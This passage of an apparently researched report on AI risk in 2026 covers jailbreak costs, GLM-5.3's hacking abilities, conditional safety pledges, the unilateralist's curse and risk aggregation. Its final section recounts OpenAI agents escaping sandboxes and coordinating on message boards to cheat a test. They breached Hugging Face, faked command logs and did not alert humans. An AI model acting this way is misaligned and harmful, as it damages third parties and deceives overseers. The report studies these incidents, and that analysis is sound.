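| DeepSeek | No policy | F (0.47) | Not tested |
| Mistral | No policy | F (last) | Not tested |

Google DeepMind's safety policy has every element on METR's list, and the company's grade is the third best, but its model was nearly as cheap to break as one from a company with a failing grade. This is probably not because the problem is too hard, since FAR.AI also published a minimum standard for safeguards that uses only defences other leading developers already have in place.

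F5 Labs (2026), the research arm of a security company, found a similar spread in a larger group of models. The latest flagship models mostly averaged between 38 and 53 percent on performance, but their security scores ranged from 93 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 16 for Grok 4.3. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 47, though this score applies only to the unaltered model.

The jailbreak and security scores measure only resistance to misuse, though a developer that omits well-known defences against misuse may well be careless about malfunction too.

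### GLM-5.3 and the company that removed its safeguards

Z.ai took more care than is usual for a Chinese developer of open-weight models when it released GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Within days, others were offering versions with weaker safeguards.

Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported Z.ai's announcement on 14 August. By Z.ai's unverified figures, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming security flaws, slightly above the 83.8 percent of Anthropic's restricted model Mythos 5. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, scoring 54.4 percent on ExploitBench against 78 percent for Mythos 5. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training the base model used for GLM-5.2. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), this training included practice on cyber tasks specifically to make the model better at finding flaws.

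Z.ai withheld the model's weights for about two weeks while it assessed the model's security and let selected partners use it. It added filters for risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. It planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese developer had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying an open release.

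Z.ai had a reasonable argument for publishing the weights. It wanted small security teams and open-source maintainers to have advanced defensive tools, and thought a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. Hugging Face had said a month earlier that it used GLM-5.2 to defend itself against the OpenAI agent that broke into its systems. Z.ai also promised to audit selected open-source projects and give their developers access to the model for defensive work.

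Z.ai released the weights later in August under a licence that lets people modify and resell the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, where organisations must register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Z.ai's filters, monitoring and checks on users did not apply to people who downloaded the weights.

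The American and commercial evaluations came after the release, so they could not affect it. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and Anthropic on 29 September, and Irregular's results came out in October. The previous model, GLM-5.2, had also been out for 22 days when CAISI (2026) finished assessing it on 8 July and found that its safeguards did not stop it from helping agents develop exploits.

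A developer that controls its model can still act on a test done after release. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the US government restricted access because of a jailbreak, and Anthropic restored the model worldwide on 1 July after dealing with the problem, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Nobody could have restricted access to the copies of GLM-5.3 that people had already downloaded.

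Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks by itself. Kumari reports that it succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome, compared with 56 of 410 for Claude Mythos Preview. In another experiment, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention over a day, the model found several unknown browser flaws and combined them into a working attack. It refused a plainly malicious request, but Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models.

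Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it gains if customers distrust open ones. It also chose the tests and ran them on its own products. The comparison of safeguards was somewhat unequal, because the 100 percent figure comes from a version with altered weights, and outsiders cannot alter Claude's. This difference comes from Z.ai's decision to publish the weights and does not show that its training was careless.

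Other testers' results support much of what Anthropic found. Anthropic said its findings on GLM-5.3's abilities broadly matched CAISI's, and The Straits Times reports that the model refused none of the offensive tasks in Irregular's tests. FAR.AI's leaderboard gives some independent support to the claim about Claude. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

Abliteration is a start-up founded in Palo Alto in 2025. In September it began selling a modified model based on GLM-5.3, part of a line it advertises as AI that "doesn't say no", according to Gizmodo's *While AI industry frets over safeguards one company is building a model*. Customers can use it through a web browser or connect their own software to it. One of the founders says the aim is to help defenders move quickly by showing them what attackers could do. Some security companies find such models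 useful for simulated attacks, while others prefer to adapt existing models themselves.

SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* reports that the company offers customers a moderation tool for setting their own limits and is working on ways to prevent violence, but had no robust identity checks. Z.ai had planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for users it had verified. About a month later, a customer in California could buy similar abilities without that check. Abliteration needed only a published model and a different view of which risks were worth taking.

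### Chinese developers that held something back

By November, several of China's largest developers were more cautious. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its newest flagship Qwen model without its weights, although earlier Qwen models were among the most downloaded open-weight models in the world. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said that the cyber abilities of models, and soon their biological abilities, would become strong enough to do real harm.

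This is good evidence that Chinese developers do not always publish whatever they can build. It is weaker evidence that they would hold back without government pressure, because the Chinese government had proposed an export ban on some hacking tools the month before, and a company that expects a ban has a good reason to comply early. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since customers who cannot download its best model have to pay to use it on Alibaba's terms.

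The reductions are also only partial. Kimi K3.1 Pro still performed far better at hacking than its predecessor on Moonshot's own test. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Bloomberg that removing hacking material from a model's training balances cost and effectiveness well but cannot eliminate the risk.

Competition also spread a safety practice in this case. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, through its Project Glasswing programme, and Z.ai described its own staged release in similar language. Developers can copy a rival's restraint too, particularly if it looks responsible and delays release by only two weeks.

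### Rules that depend on what rivals do

The most cautious companies have been loosening their written commitments. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Seven months earlier, METR had counted all four among the companies with conditions for halting development. The table above therefore overstates their current commitments to pause.

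Anthropic made the clearest change when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective 24 February 2026, and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 says the company may lower its own requirements if another leading developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. The clause does not mention a lead. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the rival has done this, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's.

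The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework is vaguer. It presents its measures as recommendations to the whole industry, because some of them do little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. Google's own adoption may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures.

The best argument for such clauses concerns misuse. An attacker who can break Grok's weakest safeguards for $24 has little reason to spend more than $14,000 on Claude. Once a careless developer makes a dangerous ability available, a careful developer's safeguards mostly inconvenience its honest customers. An unconditional promise to pause could also make careful companies fall behind and leave the strongest models to the others, as Karnofsky feared. And if a company would abandon its promise under pressure anyway, the public is better off knowing the conditions in advance.

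The argument from misuse does not apply to malfunction, because attackers look for the weakest model, while accidents happen wherever a faulty model is running. Suppose safeguards lower the chance of a serious malfunction in one company's model from 2 percent to 0.5 percent. The company's users and everyone near them benefit whether or not a rival has safeguards. A clause that makes sense for a model's refusal to help hackers is therefore a poor reason to relax the monitoring of an agent that might escape.

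A different weakness of Anthropic's condition is that it would not require any developer to pause in a close race. If three developers are within a few weeks of each other, for example, none has a significant lead. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leader's safety also falls as its lead shrinks, and Anthropic's policy comes close to making that pattern a rule. A developer could be exempt from pausing even if its rivals are careful, because the condition depends on how close they are.

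Companies also judge for themselves whether the conditions hold. OpenAI says it does not know what standards its rivals follow, so it would struggle to confirm that a rival's safeguards are worse, at least for a closed model. Open-weight models are easier to examine, so they may be the most likely excuse for other developers to lower their standards. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits how far a company can lower its standards, but that limit would be very low if the rival were very careless.

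### The pauses and withheld releases of 2026

Companies that weakened their safety promises still sometimes held a model back. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from commercial release (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). It was still not generally available in November. Anthropic regarded it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and wanted to give defenders a head start. Defenders used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

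This fits the February rule well, because Anthropic believed it was ahead, but it is little evidence of what the company would do if it were tied with a competitor. Withholding a model from customers also sets a developer back less than stopping work, since it can keep using the model in-house and training the next one.

The summer's incidents led to more disruptive decisions. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI took a two-week pause from the part of its training meant to prepare its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks. OpenAI paused training again in September after the sandbox escape. It then shelved the October release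 of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

Both of these large companies stopped without waiting for their rivals to agree to do the same. This counts against the strongest argument for conditional clauses, which is that a leading developer cannot realistically hold back unless others do too.

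GLM-5.3 is a more direct test of OpenAI's clause because it came close to the situation the clause describes. It had strong hacking skills and weak safeguards, and anyone could download it. OpenAI still required organisations to register for its own most capable cyber models, and Greg Brockman publicly warned about open-weight models with such skills. The worst fear about these clauses was that the first careless release would lower everyone's standards, and that did not happen here. OpenAI's own accidents and government attention probably had more to do with this outcome than the wording of its framework.

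Critics of the clauses can cite the same events. The training pauses came after something had already gone wrong, whereas safety policies are supposed to work earlier, when a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous threshold. A developer that stops only after an agent has broken into another company is relying on the first serious failure being survivable and repairable. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was better in this respect because it came from internal tests, although even those followed a summer of incidents.

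The pauses of known length were also short compared with the leads developers have over each other. A two-week delay uses up about an eighth of a four-month lead. A developer that needed six months to understand a dangerous model would lose that lead and fall behind, and nothing in 2026 showed that OpenAI or Anthropic would accept that. AISI has since tested a GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI did not permanently stop work on the Astra models.

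The US government imposed some of the year's restrictions itself, ordering the one on Fable 5 and limiting access to GPT-5.6. A developer whose best model leaves the market risks losing customers to rivals. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after the government acted against Fable 5. The South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that the restrictions had created an opening for Chinese rivals and raised doubts about how far businesses could rely on American AI. It is not clear how many customers Anthropic lost, but a board deciding whether to pause voluntarily would have to consider the same risk. Gan's model suggests that if only one company slows down, the world gets about a quarter of the safety a common rule would bring.

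## How the risk adds up across developers and deployments

OpenAI and Anthropic can hold back their own models, but not those of other developers. As more developers become able to deploy a dangerous system, it becomes more likely that one of them will, even if they all mean well. Each deployment has its own chance of going wrong, so the total risk grows with each one.

### One optimist is enough

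The most optimistic developer is likely to deploy first. This is an instance of the unilateralist's curse, which can arise wherever one member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of Thomas Austin, a livestock farmer who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

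The same paper's mathematical model fits a decision to deploy. Let V be the true value of a deployment to the world, which is negative if the deployment does more harm than good. Each developer estimates V with some error and deploys if its estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution centred on zero, so a developer is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. Now measure everything in standard deviations of that error, and suppose that V is −1. A developer deploys only if it overestimates V by more than 1, which happens 16 percent of the time. The probability that at least one of N developers deploys is

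1 − (1 − 0.16)ᴺ

If each developer independently judges correctly 84 percent of the time, the chance that at least one misjudges is 50 percent with four developers, 58 percent with five and 82 percent with ten. Whether anyone deploys depends on the highest estimate, which gets further from the truth as the group grows, even though the average gets closer.

The curse is weaker when the harm is obvious to nearly everyone. If V is −2, a single developer has a 2 percent chance of deploying, and the chance that at least one of five deploys is 11 percent. But people's estimates of the danger from ASI differ enormously, so even a very harmful deployment may lie only one or two standard deviations below zero. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that people have little data on rare disasters and must rely on models, so their views differ greatly and the curse is stronger.

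Developers who read the same research will share some of their errors. If half of the variance in each error is common to all five, the chance that at least one deploys at V = −1 falls from 58 to about 41 percent. Competition raises this chance because real developers also stand to gain privately, whereas those in the model care only about the common good. If the private gain is worth half a standard deviation to each developer, a single developer deploys 31 percent of the time and at least one of five deploys 84 percent of the time.

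In discussing who should have a vote on such a step, Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people could have acquired the means to take it but never did because they decided early on that it was a bad idea. Those who can act are therefore more favourable to it than people in general. Something similar probably happened with ASI, since few people who thought it too dangerous to build would have founded a company to build it.

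### Why the curse may be weaker in practice

A developer that knows about the curse can correct for it. Its decision matters only if nobody else deploys, and in that case the others have probably judged the system too dangerous. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* analyses what happens when people reason this way. Suppose 15 people can each publish a risky paper, and each one's private impression of it is right 75 percent of the time. If they all follow their impressions, a harmful paper comes out about 99 percent of the time. If they take the others into account, each person with a favourable impression publishes only about 15 percent of the time. A harmful paper then comes out about 43 percent of the time, and the group fails to publish a good one 18 percent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 percent of the time.

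Bostrom and colleagues get a similar improvement by raising the threshold for action. In one version of their model, four developers do best if each deploys only when it estimates the system's value to be above 1 instead of above 0. The chance that at least one of them deploys a system with a value of −1 then falls from 50 to 9 percent, while a system with a value of +1 is still deployed 94 percent of the time. The higher threshold therefore rarely blocks a good system, but to use it, a developer has to realise that it is in this position and know roughly how many others are. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually do this calculation. A chief executive who considers rivals timid may also see their restraint as an opportunity.

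Institutions can make up for people's poor reasoning. Armstrong gives the example of a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The researcher should pass it on, because later testing exists to catch such problems. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he names future AI as an example of all three.

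*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the general worry, and cites Bostrom and colleagues' own admission that much progress seems to have come from people who defied their contemporaries. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that a bias towards it did some good. In any case, people survived the failures in that record and went on to enjoy the successes, so its good average is little comfort if one failure could be final.

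The same problem can prevent restraint. Bostrom and colleagues point out that when a result requires everyone to take part, any one member can block it. If a joint pause works only when all five developers join, the developer that values the pause least can block it.

### Adding up the chance of failure

Suppose that several developers have deployed their systems, and let pᵢ be the probability that developer i's system causes a serious malfunction over some fixed period. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 minus the chance that every system works:

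P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the formula behaves.

| Developers | Chance of at least one serious malfunction |
|---|---|
| Three careful developers at 1% each | 3% |
| The same three, plus two risk-tolerant developers at 15% each | 30% |
| The careful three improve tenfold, to 0.1% each | 28% |
| The careful three stay at 1%, and the other two improve to 7.5% each | 17% |

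Two risk-tolerant developers raise the total tenfold, and the three careful developers can barely reduce that total by improving their own models. Halving the risk from the other two, from 15 percent to 7.5, helps far more. The effect on the total is the same whether their systems become safer or each developer becomes half as likely to deploy.

The formula also applies to successive deployments. If every new model carries a 1 percent chance of a serious malfunction, the cumulative chance of at least one passes 50 percent with the 69th model. Five developers that each release three models a year would release that many in less than five years. But if developers learn enough from each model to halve the risk of the next one, the cumulative chance never reaches 2 percent. Gan's model similarly adds up danger over months, and its result also depends on how quickly safety research reduces the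 hazard.

### Failures with a common cause

Failures at different developers may be related, although this section has so far treated them as independent. Developers read the same papers, hire each other's staff, use similar training methods and sometimes start from the same published model, so a fault in one system may be present in others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that failures may coincide if essential institutions depend on the same models or infrastructure.

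Take five developers, each with a 10 percent chance of failure:

| Source of the risk | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate faults | 41% | 0.001% |
| A 5% chance of a fault that affects all five, plus separate faults | 28% | 5% |
| Entirely shared faults | 10% | 10% |

The average number of failures is the same in every row, but shared faults make failures more likely to happen together. When developers share their methods, the world is safer if a single failure would be a disaster, and more dangerous if people could handle one failing system but not five at once.

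Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the first advanced AI systems would probably be very similar. Training one would cost far more than running it, so most organisations would use copies instead of training their own. A rival that did train its own would probably imitate the method that had already worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers would also use the first system to help build later ones, which would tend to inherit its faults. Nearly all systems would then be aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people intended, or nearly all would be misaligned. If Hubinger is right, the first developer's care matters much more than the table of careful and risk-tolerant developers suggests, because others will copy its system or its method, including any faults.

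Hubinger also addressed the fear of risk-tolerant developers. He expected them to arrive only after building a system like the first one had become cheap. By then, the best systems would be so far ahead that a reckless developer's system would probably not threaten humanity's existence. Events since then make this less reassuring. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes how Kimi K3 approached the performance of the best US models at a fraction of the cost, and most estimates of the lag are between three and seven months. A few months could still be a wide gap if AI were improving very quickly, for instance by automating its own development. Hubinger's argument is therefore strongest if frontier progress is extremely fast, which would itself be dangerous.

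Some of Hubinger's readers doubted that similar methods would lead to similar goals. One expected developers to use the same algorithms but fine-tune their models (train them further) on different data, and thought alignment depended heavily on fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly selects a task it can already do, without changing its underlying goals. Another reader suggested that a second developer might skip the safety work if the model did everyday tasks just as well without it. Hubinger thought developers would find it easiest and least risky to copy the first developer's safety methods along with everything else.

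Abliteration's altered version of GLM-5.3 is evidence against that last reply, since some customers wanted a model without the usual refusals. But a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its other tendencies. If GLM-5.3 had learned a wrong goal, altered versions of it might well have the same goal, even if they refused very different requests.

### Copies that nobody can recall

A fault shared by all copies of a model is much easier to fix when one company runs them and can replace them all at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can only offer a corrected version. Each user must then choose to install it, and those who have modified the old version must redo their changes.

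Suppose a model has a 0.5 percent chance of causing a serious malfunction each month. If its developer withdraws it after two months, the total risk is about 1 percent. If copies stay in use for five years with the same combined monthly risk, the total is 26 percent. In practice the risk would probably fall as most people moved to newer models, but nobody could make the remaining users stop.

Publishing a model's weights also lets more people decide how it runs. According to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Hugging Face offers thousands of modified open-weight models from which people have deliberately removed every safeguard. OpenAI delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety testing, yet hundreds of versions without safeguards have appeared since its release.

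Much research on keeping AI under control assumes that the operator wants this and will take basic precautions. Someone who downloads a model may take none. In April 2023, an anonymous developer set up an agent called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It did no serious damage, and this was deliberate misuse rather than an accident, but someone willing to try it would hardly worry about an accidental malfunction.

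The publisher's tests also cannot cover abilities that people learn to bring out later. Meta published its Llama 3.1 405B model in July 2024, before developers outside the leading companies had a cheap way to train a model to reason at length. By February 2025, researchers had published a set of only 1,000 worked examples for teaching this skill to an existing model. Meta could have tested Llama thoroughly before release without knowing how well it would perform after such training.

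Even a limited release can become permanent. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan.

The decision to publish closely resembles the situation Bostrom and colleagues describe. Each developer relies on its own judgement, as Transformer points out, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for the decision. If five developers have similar models and four keep theirs closed, the fifth can still make the capability public permanently.

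Supporters of open weights say that closed models are dangerous too. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, describes a July 2026 letter in which 235 companies warned that closed models can fail and that people can breach or misuse them. They are right, and a closed model used by half the world's companies could spread a fault just as widely as an open one. But the owner of a closed model can switch it off, if the owner notices the fault in time and the model has not copied itself elsewhere.

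### Controlled models as a defence

Buck Shlegeris, who heads the research group Redwood Research, thinks careful developers can also reduce the danger from other developers' models, which the calculations above do not account for. He does not expect every developer to use good safety techniques, but he argues that the world is still better off if some developers, preferably the stronger ones, have aligned or controlled models. A controlled model is one whose developer can keep it from doing serious damage even if it has the wrong goals. Aligned or controlled models could defend against attacks by uncontrolled ones, and compete with them for resources and in research.

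Suppose three careful developers each have a 1 percent chance of a serious malfunction, and two others each have a 15 percent chance. The chance of at least one serious malfunction is then about 30 percent. If defenders stop nine out of ten serious malfunctions before they become disasters, the chance of a disaster is about 3 percent. If the careful developers instead only make their own models ten times safer, the chance of a serious malfunction falls only to 28 percent. They might therefore do more good by using their models for defence, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, than by making them safer still.

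Defenders need to be stronger than the uncontrolled system they face. If someone has copied or stolen that system, it may be as capable as the defenders' own, so they would need another advantage, most plausibly more computing power. With a thousand times as many chips, they could run about a thousand times as many copies of a similar model. Careful developers would lose this advantage if they slowed down too much, or if the uncontrolled system acquired enough computing power of its own.

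The defending models must also work as intended. If Hubinger is right that most systems will share the same faults, they may fail at the same time as the models they guard against, or cooperate with them. A 10 percent chance that the defence fails completely would nearly double the risk of disaster in the example, from about 3 to 6 percent.

Some attacks are also much easier to carry out than to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the open letter in a July 2026 statement on the company's website, doubting that broad access to AI necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Anthropic has a commercial interest in such doubts, although Amodei opposed a ban on open-weight models in the same statement. His example concerns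 misuse, but an uncontrolled system trying to harm people could exploit the same imbalance.

Defenders also need permission to act, since a model can hardly protect a hospital network or a power grid without access to it. If people approve every step, the defence may be too slow against a system that acts without approval, but if they let the model act alone, a fault in it could damage the systems it protects.

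### Where the arithmetic misleads

Sienicki and Sienicki divide a catastrophe into four steps: the first failure, its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, and the loss of any chance to recover. Each step needs its own argument, though people sometimes treat the probability of a malfunction as the probability of a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to estimate the probability of extinction. Suppose that a system has a 15 percent chance of a serious malfunction, and that each of three later barriers stops half of the failures that reach it. The chance of a disaster is then less than 2 percent. It would be higher if the barriers had a common weakness, since a system able to get past one might also get past the others.

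The formula also leaves out what people learn from accidents. Suppose that small accidents are nine times as common as disasters, and that all developers stop after the first event of either kind. A disaster would come first only one time in ten, so its total probability cannot exceed 10 percent, however many systems developers deploy. The assumption that all developers would stop is too optimistic. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, then resumed it.

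Hubinger did not expect such a warning from deceptive systems, because systems with similar goals could wait until they were able to act together and win. Another researcher compared them to a mutinous crew that keeps quiet until it is strong enough to take the ship. A critic answered that people deceive each other for small gains all the time, and saw no reason why AI systems would deceive only when trying to take over the world. Assuming gradual progress and no solution to the problem in the meantime, the critic guessed there was a 95 percent chance of a warning that caused minor damage, a 60 percent chance of one that caused major damage, and a 20 percent chance of a failed takeover attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol's fairly open cheating supports the critic's view for present models, but a much more capable system might be better at waiting.

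Nobody knows p for an ASI, and averaging people's guesses can distort the total risk. Suppose two theories are equally likely. Under one, ASI is safe with present methods. Under the other, each deployment by a risk-tolerant developer has a 30 percent chance of ending in disaster. The average is 15 percent, and for 20 such developers the formula gives a 96 percent chance of at least one disaster. The correct answer is about 50 percent, because if the first theory is true, there is no disaster no matter how many developers deploy.

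The finding that careful developers can barely lower the total also depends on the risk assumed for each developer. A risk-tolerant developer with a much weaker model might add a risk of only 0.1 percent. With two such developers and the careful three at 1 percent each, the total would be 3.2 percent, nearly all of it from the careful developers. If those three then cut their risk to 0.1 percent each, the total would fall to 0.5 percent. The finding therefore depends heavily on how much riskier one developer's deployments are than another's, which nobody has measured. FAR.AI's estimates of what it costs to break a model's safeguards differ by a factor of more than 45 between developers, but they concern misuse and may be only weakly related to how often a model malfunctions.

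## What AI agents did outside their limits in 2026

In 2026, AI agents broke into computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The best-documented cases happened during tests of the agents' hacking skill. Testers usually switch off some safeguards for these tests, which is safe only if the agents cannot reach systems outside the test environment, and several times they reached them.

### The test behind the Hugging Face attack

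The largest incident began with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it got in. In July, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on these tasks. The company meant to keep each agent in its own sandbox, with no internet access and no contact with the others.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) attributes about 95 percent of the agents in the attack to an internal research model and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist with difficult work and to cooperate with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

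Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 198 of them. These made up 22 percent of the test, but 93 percent of the tasks that agents went on to discuss with each other. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

(93/198) ÷ (7/700) ≈ 47

Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join the discussions. An agent that rarely gives up when it cannot succeed in the permitted way has a lot of time to look for other ways.

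### Warnings in May and June

OpenAI's agents had been getting around their limits for two months. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on online files it could not reach. It tried and failed to reach the internet by breaking into Artifactory, a service that supplied the agents with software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note on the same service asking whether anyone had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used these notes to help them reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of the activity at around the same time.

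On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the service. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call responders said the run did not need to stop. It continued until the service crashed on 4 July. OpenAI then discovered the full intrusion, rebuilt the service, blocked the route the agents had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. When it resumed the tests on 7 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

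Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The July repairs closed one route to the internet, but the agents still had impossible tasks and plenty of time, and they were online again just after midnight on 8 July.

### Twelve hundred agents and an imaginary check

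Later that day, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on a new message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

The agents quickly worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. METR believes they could have achieved a perfect score by submitting these flags. But the agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and thought that a scorer would also examine their records and fail any agent that had not used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool this scorer, although OpenAI had not set up such a check.

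One agent became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, so that others could learn from the results. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, but it found no sign that the group had discovered a general way to cheat by 13 July.

The agents turned to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for clues about the scoring. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a way to make Hugging Face's servers reveal internal files. By the afternoon, another agent was running its own commands there. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code on a single machine to having administrator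 access across several groups of servers.

About 700 agents took part in the attack. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took internal credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base for the attack. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

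### What the agents wrote about the attack

METR had access to the agents' written reasoning and used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. An agent could have several motives. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 mentioned helping the other agents. OpenAI describes the aim more simply, as cheating by finding the solutions online.

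On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test and had no evident wish to harm Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The incident was a malfunction, not misuse, and an ordinary goal was enough to cause it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a model is safe because it has no hostile goal.

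Many agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few showed more restraint. One recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system), but the hacking continued.

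No agent is known to have told a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered it. They decided that reporting was not their task or saw no easy way to do it. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead.

At least 96 transcripts contained faked records. The agents had found a way to make the record show one command while the computer ran another. All the examples METR found were small trials, and the agents wrote far more about deceiving the automatic scorer than about deceiving people. But human investigators use the same records, so a trick that fooled the scorer could have misled them too.

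### How OpenAI found out

The attack had mostly died down before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped at the same time. METR suspects an outside process ended their runs but does not know which one. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July and announced the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data had been affected.

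OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, because of a different intrusion in which agents had broken out into its research systems. In a separate run, agents based on another internal model had found material left by the earlier agents and used it to regain administrator rights. Material that one model leaves on a shared system can therefore help another model after the first has stopped.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files during its investigation and contacted the company so that it could revoke them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This was nine days after the agents had first extracted files from Hugging Face's servers and twelve days after they had got back onto the internet. Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials in response to the attack.

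OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since installed, which examines models' reasoning and actions, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In early experiments, the instructions and software that surround its models in commercial products reduced their tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for. If the results are roughly right, a customer's agent is much less likely to behave this way, but OpenAI also did some of its riskiest internal work without useful protections that it had.

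### Anthropic's search through its own records

OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began checking whether its models had done anything similar. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of the 141,006 test runs it checked, a Claude model had broken into the systems of a real organisation. Three organisations were affected in total.

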